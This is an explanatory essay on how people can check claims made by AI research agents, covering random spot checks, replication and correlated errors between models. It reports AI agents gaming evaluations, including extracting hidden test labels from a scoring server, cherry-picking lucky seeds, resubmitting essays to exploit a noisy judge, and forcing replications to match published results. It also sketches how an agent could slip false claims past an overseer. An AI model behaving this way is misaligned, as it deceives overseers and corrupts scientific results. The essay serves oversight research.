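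Kosmos was much worse at interpretations, which readers probably care about most because they explain what the analyses mean. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so Kosmos's true accuracy on them could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

### Matching work that Kosmos had not seen

Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries. Three of them reproduce results from manuscripts that Kosmos did not open during its run. In one case, neuroscientists had cooled the brains of mice to protect them from injury and measured the chemicals in the brains, but had not yet published their analysis. Given the measurements, Kosmos reached the same main conclusion. Nine of its top 15 chemicals were also in the neuroscientists' top 15, and its estimates of how much they had changed were almost identical.

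Another manuscript, about the wiring of neurons, was already public, so the models behind Kosmos could have been trained on it. The team reran Kosmos with models trained before the manuscript appeared, and the new run reproduced both main results. In the original run, Kosmos wrongly rejected one similarity between species, and its software produced some impossible averages, which the researchers left out of their comparison.

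The matches are good evidence that Kosmos can analyze data competently, but weaker evidence about the mice, because Kosmos and the neuroscientists used the same measurements. Kosmos also concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues concede that the data can't settle this without another experiment, because the measurements show how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it.

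### Caffeine, arginine and yeast

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system proposes hypotheses about baker's yeast and a robot called Eve tests them. The university announced the work in September 2026, in Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026). The research paper by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, reports nine hypotheses, including several that failed. One that succeeded was about caffeine, which slows the growth of yeast:

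1. A program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and compared the patterns with published measurements of amino acids in mutant strains. This gave 1,933 hypotheses. One was that yeast containing less of the amino acid arginine is more resistant to caffeine.
2. If that is right, extra arginine should make caffeine more harmful, which is easier to test.
3. Agents running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote several experimental plans, picked one and turned it into instructions for the machines. The system chose another amino acid, alanine, as a negative control, because its statistical model had found no link between alanine and caffeine resistance. A person checked that the plan was safe.
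4. The robot filled the small wells of a plate with yeast and different combinations of caffeine and amino acids, with about ten wells for each combination. It grew the yeast for 20 hours and tracked how cloudy each well became.
5. A fixed statistical program estimated the effect of each addition, and a mass spectrometer measured the chemicals inside the cells.

Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53.4%. Arginine alone reduced it by 2.5% for each millimole per liter (mM). When the yeast received both, each mM of arginine reduced growth by a further 19.0%, beyond what the two separate effects would produce. At a dose of 5 mM, the separate effects would leave

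0.466 × 0.975⁵ ≈ 41% of normal growth,

and the extra effect reduces this to

41% × 0.81⁵ ≈ 14%.

Arginine at this dose caused an additional reduction of 65%, compared with 31.6% for alanine. The cells that received the most arginine also contained more of it, as intended.

This is much better evidence than the original pattern in the mutants. A mutant with little arginine is missing a gene, and the missing gene could cause both the low arginine and the resistance to caffeine. In the robot's experiment, the yeast in every well had the same genes, and only the additions differed. Any consistent difference in growth must therefore come from the additions or from how the robot handled the wells. Hacking's biologist, who injected fluid into a cell and watched the image change, relied on the same reasoning. The yeast's growth also doesn't depend on how persuasively an agent writes its report.

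The other hypotheses show how much the experiments were needed:

| Effect on the yeast's resistance | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| As predicted | Arginine and caffeine; glutamate and spermine; aminoadipate and formic acid |
| Opposite to the prediction | Glutamate and formic acid; glutamine and acetic acid; lysine and very sugary surroundings |
| No clear effect | Arginine and lithium; proline and lactic acid; proline and formic acid |

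Of the six clear effects, three went in the predicted direction, which is what guessing would give on average. Nine hypotheses are too few to show that the system's predictions are worthless. But each hypothesis came from real data by a sensible method, and an overseer who accepted all nine without a test would have been wrong about six.

A prediction can be correct even if its explanation is wrong. As the system had predicted, glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, a compound that cells also make themselves. The expected cause was a rise in glutamate inside the cells, but measurements showed no rise.

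### When one system designs, runs and interprets the test

The Chalmers system chose its own controls, and they worked badly. A negative control should do nothing, so that any effect of the real treatment can be seen clearly. In all seven of the first experiments, the control had a statistically significant effect on growth. In the test of glutamate and formic acid, the control was alanine, which helped the yeast so much that it almost canceled the effect of the acid.

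The growth medium may be part of the reason. It normally contained no amino acids, so adding any of them was a substantial change. The result for arginine still holds, because arginine's effect was about twice as large as alanine's, but some of that effect may not be specific to arginine. Arginine also contains more nitrogen than alanine. A biologist from outside the project would probably have asked for several controls, including one that supplied as much nitrogen as arginine does.

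The system chose alanine as the control using the same statistical model that had produced the hypothesis. If the model is wrong about which amino acids matter, the hypothesis and the control can both be wrong for the same reason. A person who picks the control separately is less likely to share that mistake.

Interpretation is another weak point. The system's follow-up hypothesis was that aminoadipate, a chemical related to lysine, would protect yeast from formic acid. Yeast given both chemicals did better than expected from their separate effects, by 7% for each mM, and Brunnsåker and colleagues call this a partial rescue. But each chemical is highly toxic by itself. Once one has nearly stopped growth, the other can't do as much additional damage, so the statistics would look like a rescue even if aminoadipate gave no protection. Brunnsåker and colleagues mention this possibility.

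Nothing suggests that the Chalmers system was trying to get positive results. An agent with that aim could get them while running a real experiment and reporting real numbers. It could pick the dose at which a harmless compound starts to look harmful, choose a control unlikely to show an effect, or discard inconvenient wells as outliers after seeing how the yeast in them grew. It could also propose only claims that biologists already know to be true, which would pass every test but add no new knowledge.

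Some features of the Chalmers system make this harder. An ordinary program, not a language model, does the statistics, and it excludes outliers by a fixed rule and reports them. A database keeps the failed hypotheses and every query to the language models. About a third of the mass-spectrometer runs measured reference samples, which let the researchers correct for drift in the instrument.

None of this replaces a repeat by another laboratory. The system tested each hypothesis on its own plate, so the ten wells for each combination shared a plate and a set of stock solutions. People had prepared those solutions by hand, and a mislabeled bottle would have affected all ten wells.

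### Anthropic's unexplained enzymes

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a molecular biology finding that has been publicized more than the yeast work but tested less completely. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defense against viruses that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. People first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA, so a similar pattern elsewhere is interesting.

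Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed a series of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. Anthropic calls the combination of the enzyme, a partner gene and the repeats ART.

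The announcement combines several claims, and the evidence from outside the agent system differs a great deal between them:

| Claim | Evidence from outside the agent system |
|---|---|
| The repeats lie next to the enzyme's gene | Anyone with the DNA sequence can look |
| The virus makes short RNAs from the repeats | Laboratory tests by Anthropic's scientists, and published data on another team's infected bacteria |
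| The enzyme is active | None yet |
| The enzyme acts on those RNAs | None yet |
| What the system does for the virus | Unknown |

The published data are particularly useful because they existed before the search, so neither the agents nor Anthropic could have shaped them. They show that the short RNAs made up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which would be a lot if they had no function. Anthropic's laboratory tests are more independent than the yeast experiments in one respect, because human scientists did all the lab work. But those scientists work for Anthropic, which built the agents and announced the discovery.

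A biologist in Copenhagen has since disputed how original the finding is. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that he said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. He also said that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The match is further evidence that the system is real if Claude got nothing from the team, but it adds little if Claude did. The data on infected bacteria are equally strong evidence either way, so the dispute is mostly about who deserves the credit.

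Anthropic arranged a more independent test for an earlier project, in which Claude designed small proteins to stick to chosen targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Outside testing was easier here because a firm can measure whether a protein sticks to its target without knowing how Claude designed it. Nobody yet knows what to measure to find out what ART does.

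### Cheap ideas and slow tests

A computer can often check a formal proof in minutes, but even a simple laboratory test of whether a protein sticks takes weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

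Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave the company's agent Co-Scientist a problem that his team had spent most of a decade solving. The problem was how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics, and the team had not yet published the answer. Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations, with the right one at the top. Penadés could recognize it because his team had already done the experiments, which someone with only the list would still have had to do.

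The same essay describes a search for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, picked two drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's worked and two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging, but if two of the five drugs work, three chosen at random will include both of them 30% of the time. A drug that works on cells in a dish may still fail in patients, and finding out takes years.

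Robots give only limited help with physical tests. Google DeepMind points out that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and that cells still need time to grow. The Chalmers system tested seven of its 1,933 hypotheses in its first round. At 20 hours of growth each, one plate at a time, testing them all would take about four and a half years nonstop. More robots would shorten this, but having an agent produce more hypotheses costs much less than adding robots.

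### Choosing which claims to test

An overseer who can't test everything should start with the checks that take the least work. Before running an experiment on proline and formic acid, the Chalmers system searched its own database and found that it had used proline as a control in an earlier test with formic acid. Those data showed no sign of the predicted effect, so other hypotheses could be tested first.

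Among the remaining claims, it makes sense to give priority to those that would do the most harm if false, such as a claim that a drug is safe, and to those whose truth is most uncertain. If Kosmos's accuracy rates hold up, an overseer will usually learn more from testing one of its interpretations (58% accurate) than one of its data analyses (85%).

An agent can learn which claims the overseer prioritizes. If the overseer always tests the most important or surprising ones, an agent trying to get false claims accepted can make them look minor and unsurprising. The overseer should therefore pick some claims at random, so that every claim has a chance of being tested. The agent has to submit all its claims before the draw and must not be able to see or influence the random numbers.

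Random testing of a small share still misses a lot. Suppose that an agent submits 10 false claims among many true ones, and the overseer tests each claim with a probability of 10%. Each false claim has a 90% chance of escaping, so the chance that the overseer tests none of them is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

The chance of testing none depends on how many false claims there are and on the share tested:

| False claims | 10% tested | 25% tested | 50% tested |
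|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 24% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.02% | Almost zero |

These figures assume that a test always exposes a false claim. If a test exposes a false claim only 80% of the time, the chance that all 10 false claims go undetected at the 10% testing rate rises from 35% to 43% (0.92¹⁰).

Spot checks are therefore poor at catching a single important error, but good at revealing that an agent is often wrong. They also give an unbiased estimate of the agent's error rate, which an overseer can't get by testing only suspicious claims. The estimate is rough with few tests. If 10 random claims all pass, up to 26% of the agent's claims could still be false, at 95% confidence.

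Random checks may also discourage cheating if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. If each claim has a 10% chance of being tested, a false claim escapes testing nine times out of ten, so the penalty has to be more than nine times as large as the gain. It isn't obvious what would count as a penalty for an AI system. Developers could build one into its training, or an overseer could reject everything else the agent submitted in the same batch. Neither would prevent honest mistakes.

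The best plan is probably to combine random selection with the other priorities. Suppose an overseer has 100 claims and can run 20 tests. If all 20 go to the claims that look most important, they will miss all 10 false claims that an agent has hidden among the other 80. If the overseer spends 8 tests on the most important claims and draws the other 12 at random from the remaining 92, the chance of missing all 10 falls to about 23%. Once a false claim fails a test, the overseer has a good reason to run more tests of that agent's work.

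## A network of 936 research agents: independent confirmation

An overseer who can run only 20 tests could get many more by having other agents repeat the work. Between August 19 and November 12, 2026, researchers tried this by connecting 936 research agents from 35 laboratories to a shared preprint server, a site for posting papers before formal review. The agents could publish there, criticize one another's papers and rerun one another's experiments.

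Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led the study, with co-authors at MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and elsewhere. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how the network grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People supplied the computers, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms that they set up themselves. Most of the experiments involved fairly small open language models, so that other agents could check a result by running the code.

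The agents therefore had almost everything they needed to confirm one another's findings. It is less clear how independent the confirmations were, since about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

### Reading the paper and running the code

In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal whose editor and referees were agents. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the weakness. The agent editor commented that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

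If an objection counts as a failed check, the referees passed 6 of the 16 corrected papers and 5 of the 16 broken ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.2, so a pass would raise the chance that a paper is sound from 50% to about 55%. Sixteen pairs are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but the referees were clearly poor at telling the two groups apart.

The referees' criticisms were more useful as a list of things to test. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the data that the papers' authors had deposited:

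| Referee's rating of the criticism | Number tested | Overturned the paper's main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

About half of the major criticisms were decisive, and nobody could tell which ones until the script had run. An overseer who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 decisive ones. These figures count criticisms, not flaws, so they don't show what share of all flaws the agents would catch by running code.

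Reading the code also helped. When the referees ran out of credits, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

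In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication without being warned, 32 times in all. This may have been easier because the network came to give negative results as much credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

The agents were much worse at interpreting their numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed, although a small study can easily miss a real one. At one point agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself, a mistake that recalculating the graph would not have revealed.

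Other tests have also found that AI reviewers miss many errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers, had 12 AI systems review them, and used a panel of language models to judge which errors the reviews caught. A person checked every verdict for one paper and found that the reviews had caught 31% of the planted errors, compared with the panel's figure of 35%. In every disagreement, the panel had counted an error as caught when the person had not.

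Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the network's agents produced more rigorous research than people do. Two Gemini models read 202 of the agents' papers and 202 matching human ones, and gave the agents 9.02 out of 10 for rigor and the humans 7.00. This comparison needs some caution because the judges saw only the text, which the journal's experience suggests is a poor guide. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

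### Three ways to repeat a study

Agents in the network also audited published findings by recalculating them from the saved output files, and they got the same result for every claim they tested. According to *刚刚，alphaXiv甩出AI Agent专属预印本服务器* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, 93.8% of 23,811 traced statistics matched the saved outputs exactly. Most of the rest differed only in rounding, scaling or sign. This shows careful record-keeping, but the study with the leaked answers could have passed the same audit.

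One of the network's findings shows how much more a confirmation can involve. An agent took a language model and a version of it that had become better at mathematics through further training. It gave the original model the trained model's "prompt cache", which holds the stored results of processing a question. The original model then achieved 86% of the trained model's improvement on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Another agent could try to confirm this in three ways:

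- It could rerun the same code on the same models. This would expose an invented number, and new random seeds might expose a lucky one. But if a bug had let answers slip into the cache, the rerun would repeat the error.
- It could repeat the study from its description, writing new code without looking at the old. The bug would probably disappear. If the trained model had seen the MATH-500 problems before, though, the new code would give the same misleading result.
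- It could reach the conclusion by another route. For example, it could write new problems, give the trained model the original model's cache, and see whether most of the improvement disappears. Few mistakes would produce both results.

Some agents came close to the third kind of confirmation by accident. 机器之心 reports that they reached results similar to ones human researchers published later, including some on how models fail when they learn from their own outputs. The agents can't have copied papers that did not exist yet, so the agreement supports those results better than any number of reruns would. However, the agents and the human researchers may have studied some of the same popular models.

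### Faraday, an agent trained to replicate

Repeating a study from its description used to take a skilled person weeks, which is one reason people seldom did it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to do this work. They took 100 well-known papers, blacked out individual graphs of results, and made each missing graph a task. Faraday gets the rest of the paper, internet access, one-seventh of a high-end chip, and an hour to rebuild the experiment, usually on a smaller scale, and draw the graph. Faraday is a small model that directs the much larger GPT-5.5 to write code.

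Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks. It had trained on those tasks, so its results on new tasks from other sciences are a fairer measure. It scored higher than both models on 60% of the new tasks, and its average score on them was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's.

The scores come from a judge that also runs on GPT-5.5, and its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts. The rank correlation was 0.19, so the judge and an expert put a pair of attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with about 65% for two experts. Falck and colleagues picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be better. In a separate comparison, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but these were cases where the judge had already scored Faraday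 well ahead.

The rivals' failures show how replication by agents can go wrong. One paper tests whether an agent can learn skills by exploring and then use them on new tasks. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library containing the skills the tasks needed, so it never tested whether the agent could learn them. In another task, GPT-5.5 nudged a network toward the published behavior and picked a saved version that showed it. Faraday's own coding tool tried something similar by building that network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and trained the network properly.

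These attempts could have "confirmed" the papers even if the papers were wrong. A replicating agent usually knows what result the original study claimed, and if its reward depends on matching that result, it has an incentive to force a match. Faraday seems less prone to this than the others. But its scores measure how well it replicates published results, not how often it would notice that one was false. An overseer needs to know both, and could test the second by giving Faraday papers with known errors.

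A failure would also be hard to interpret. If Faraday can't reproduce an effect in an hour on part of a chip, the effect may not exist, or the experiment may have been too small to show it.

### Norton on what a replication is worth

Scientists often call replication the gold standard, as if a successful repeat always supported a result and a failed one always counted against it. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that no general rule of this kind works. He gives an example of each combination:

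| | The replications got their usual weight | Critics gave them little weight |
|---|---|---|
| Successful replication | Bacteria and stomach ulcers | Healing by prayer |
| Failed replication | Cold fusion | Miller's ether experiment |

In 1984, the editors of the medical journal *The Lancet* could not find reviewers who believed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's evidence linking a bacterium to stomach ulcers. Another researcher repeated the work in his own laboratory and got similar results, and the journal soon published the paper. Repeating the work mattered because people suspected contamination, and contamination in one laboratory would not affect another. By contrast, skeptics of studies on whether prayer helps patients accept that researchers have repeated a positive result, but still reject the conclusion because they see no way for the prayers to affect the patients.

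Dayton Miller's case is the reverse. In 1887, physicists looked for signs that the Earth moves through an "ether" that carries light, and found none. Miller repeated the experiment with great care in 1925 and reported an ether wind of 10 kilometers per second, which contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity. Physicists kept the theory and concluded that something else had disturbed Miller's apparatus.

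A shortage of neutrons discredited cold fusion more than the number of failed replications did. After two chemists announced in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench, a US government panel listed five experiments that found excess heat and 13 that did not. But fusion on the scale the chemists claimed should have released about a billion times as many neutrons as they reported, enough to kill everyone in the room.

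Norton explains all four cases by the background facts. Some of these facts concern whether the effect could appear in the experiment, and others concern what might imitate or hide it. Successful replication tests only some of the facts about imitation. If a second operator gets the same result, the first operator's clumsiness did not cause it, but both may still have used a bad instrument.

Norton still regards replication as a powerful source of evidence. On his view, an overseer should ask which errors each replication would have exposed. The answer can often be put into numbers.

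### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that two checks each pass 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so that either one alone multiplies the odds by 9. If the checks err independently, both will pass 81% of true claims and 1% of false ones, so passing both multiplies the odds by

0.81 ÷ 0.01 = 81.

Now suppose that the second check repeats 80% of the first one's false passes. Out of 100 false claims, the first check passes 10, and the second passes 8 of those 10. If the checks still err independently on true claims, passing both multiplies the odds by only

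0.81 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 10.

The second check has added almost nothing. An overseer who tested each check separately would not notice, because each would still pass 10% of false claims. The table shows what happens to a claim that starts with a 20% chance of being true:

| Share of the first check's false passes that the second repeats | Factor for passing both | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
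| 10% (independent) | 81 | 95% |
| 30% | 27 | 87% |
| 50% | 16 | 80% |
| 80% | 10 | 72% |
| 100% | 8 | 67% |

One check alone would give 69%. In the last row, the second check makes the result slightly worse because it rejects some true claims and catches no more false ones.

An overlap of about 80% is realistic. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second panel of different models passed 44 of the 56 flawed submissions that a first panel had passed.

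### Different models, similar mistakes

A second opinion from another company's model may not be independent, because models from different companies can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

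If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. For the three models, this is 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1.3.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or a basic design, and that more accurate models agree more on their errors. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this agreement, since two good models would give the same right answer and both be marked wrong, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

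A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions in a test about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For nearly every question, at least one model gave the right answer, but overseers could not tell which one from the vote.

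This problem seems smaller in paper reviewing, though it remains. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the models agreed with human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, but they did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses the human reviewers named.

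When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues also asked nine AI systems to accept or reject papers. When given AI reviews, the nine systems unanimously disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers, compared with 5.8% when given the human reviews. Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the conference had used the human reviews to decide. But it shows that nine systems can agree mostly because they have read the same reviews.

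People are not automatically independent either. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that conference reviews of the same paper increasingly make the same points. The overlap also rose among reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written. Two reviewers who ask the same chatbot for a paper's weaknesses may provide little more independent evidence than one.

### Separate runs at Arcadia Impact

Agents can also converge when they choose the research strategy themselves. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, gave teams of Claude agents research tasks lasting up to 16 hours, with a leaderboard that showed each submission's score. It then reran two of the tasks from the beginning.

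One task was to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. The scoring test turned out to be too easy, so the agents, without being told to, invented harder tests and used them to improve their methods. In the second run, a new team also decided that the test was too easy, built harder ones and tried equivalent strategies.

The other task was to write an essay collecting evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. An AI judge scored the essay, and its scores varied from one reading to the next. The agents discovered this and resubmitted nearly identical essays until one got a high score by chance. The second run used a different Claude model, a different number of agents and more time, but the agents did the same thing. Both teams also used the same main piece of evidence, Claude's share of the changes to a widely used program for testing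 AI models.

The two teams that reported the same finding both used models from one company and started from the same instructions, so they were likely to look in the same place. Someone who saw only the two finished essays might think the teams had independently found the same important fact. Their agreement is good evidence about how Claude agents behave on this task, but it adds very little to the case that Claude is influencing researchers.

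Giving agents different roles has the same limitation. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Yue Shen's account of a protein-design competition in which his team used one agent to coordinate, another to do the work and a third to review it. The reviewer helped, but it could still miss mistakes because the agents shared assumptions.

### Which differences buy independence

An overseer can change the model, the code, the data or the kind of evidence. Each change exposes different errors:

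| What changes | Errors it can expose | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model's quirks, such as a preference for one statistic | Mistakes that most models make, and faults in shared code or data |
| Code, written from scratch | Bugs and hard-coded results | A flawed design that the new code follows faithfully |
| Data, newly collected | Lucky samples, leaked answers and mislabeled files | A measurement that doesn't capture what the claim is about |
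| Kind of evidence | Faults of the original method | Assumptions that both methods share |

Changing only the model is usually the easiest of these options and adds the least support for a finding. New code helps more when the likely error is a bug, and new data helps more when it is luck or leakage. A different kind of evidence is usually the most valuable, because it tends to bring new code and new data with it. The order can change with the case, as Norton's argument implies. For example, if the only serious worry is a typing error in a script, a second script is enough.

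It also helps to hide the original result from the second agent, because an agent that doesn't know the expected answer can't steer toward it. In controlled trials within the 936-agent network, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. The overseer can give the second agent the question and the necessary materials, then compare the results.

The agent that made the claim should have no part in arranging the confirmation. It could write a description that carries its own mistake, such as an instruction to discard certain data, into the new code. It could also ask ten copies of itself to repeat the study, then report only the two that succeeded.

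An overseer can estimate how independent two checks are by giving both the same set of claims known to be false. Suppose the first check passes 10 of 100 such claims and the second passes 8 of those 10. The estimated overlap is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the second check might nearly double the odds that a claim is true or add nothing. With 1,000 false claims and the same proportions, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%. Even at the lower end, the second check would multiply the odds by less than 1.3, and the overseer would do better to spend the money on new data.

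## Anthropic's alignment researchers: hidden data and methods fixed in advance

New data is most useful to an overseer when the agent has had no chance to adapt to it. In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which Claude agents did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In the April study, the agents could check their scores on the test data as often as they liked. In the August study, the researchers hid some of the tests and made the agents write down each method before learning how well it worked.

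*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the April study of weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and some of their feedback will be wrong. To imitate this, researchers use a weak model in place of the human. It labels training examples, often incorrectly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Ideally, the stronger model learns the task without copying the mistakes.

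The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak).

The student's score is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is its accuracy after learning from correct ones. If the weak model gets 60% of a test right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copies its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of 0. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

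### A score of 0.97, with unlimited attempts

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after a total of 800 agent-hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the weak model scored 60% on the test and the ceiling was 80%, the humans' method would score 64.6% and the agents' method 79.4%.

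The agents never received the test labels. They could send predictions to a server as often as they wanted, and it returned the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and still gamed the score.

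They did this in several ways, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- They found shortcuts in the data. On a mathematics task, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher.
- They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and built the next one on it.
- They extracted some of the hidden test labels from the scoring server.
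- On a coding task, where the model was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, they ran the programs instead.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. They had also chosen the chat task for the main experiment because it was the hardest to game. Disqualification works well for a blatant trick like extracting labels, but picking lucky seeds is more a matter of degree, and 800 hours of scored attempts would favor lucky methods even if no agent tried to exploit luck. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, although luck is very unlikely to explain most of the improvement over 0.23.

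### Trying the methods on other tasks

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. One method worked on both, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. This second method relied on the strong model's own guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

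These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents developed both methods without scores from the new tasks. There would be no reason to expect a method that exploited a quirk of the chat data to help with mathematics. But two methods and two tasks are too few to show how often the agents' ideas work on other tasks.

In another trial, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the agents' method improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this their most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tried at production scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their setup was partly to blame, because they asked the model only for a one-letter choice between two replies and its preferences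 came out too weak to correct the wrong labels. This explanation is reasonable, but the April methods still have no demonstrated benefit for a production model.

The researchers had tried to protect the tests against shortcuts by including problems from a different distribution than the training data. In mathematics, the training problems came from one large collection, and some of the test problems came from AIME, an American high-school competition. For code, the extra test problems were harder than the training problems. A method that had only learned quirks of the training data should have done badly on these problems.

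Some shortcuts passed anyway, and the patterns they relied on may have held in both sets of data. AIME problems differ from the training problems, but the most common answer can be the right one for both. On the coding task, an agent had learned to group programs by the AI model that wrote them and to work out which groups contained more errors. Harder problems would not necessarily disrupt that pattern, since a model that often fails on medium problems will usually fail on hard ones too.

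A test on different data catches a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. An overseer should find out what the method relies on before choosing the new data. For the coding shortcut, a useful test would contain programs by authors the agent had never encountered. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets and letting the agents work with several datasets from the start.

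### How quickly hidden data wears out

Each score an agent receives reveals a little about the hidden data, so a test set becomes less reliable with use, and how much less depends on what the agent does with the scores. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude agents eight machine-learning tasks with validation sets that they could query repeatedly, and kept further data back. Under neutral instructions, the agents' gains mostly seemed genuine. When agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs, they did more than 10% better on the validation data than on the held-back data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

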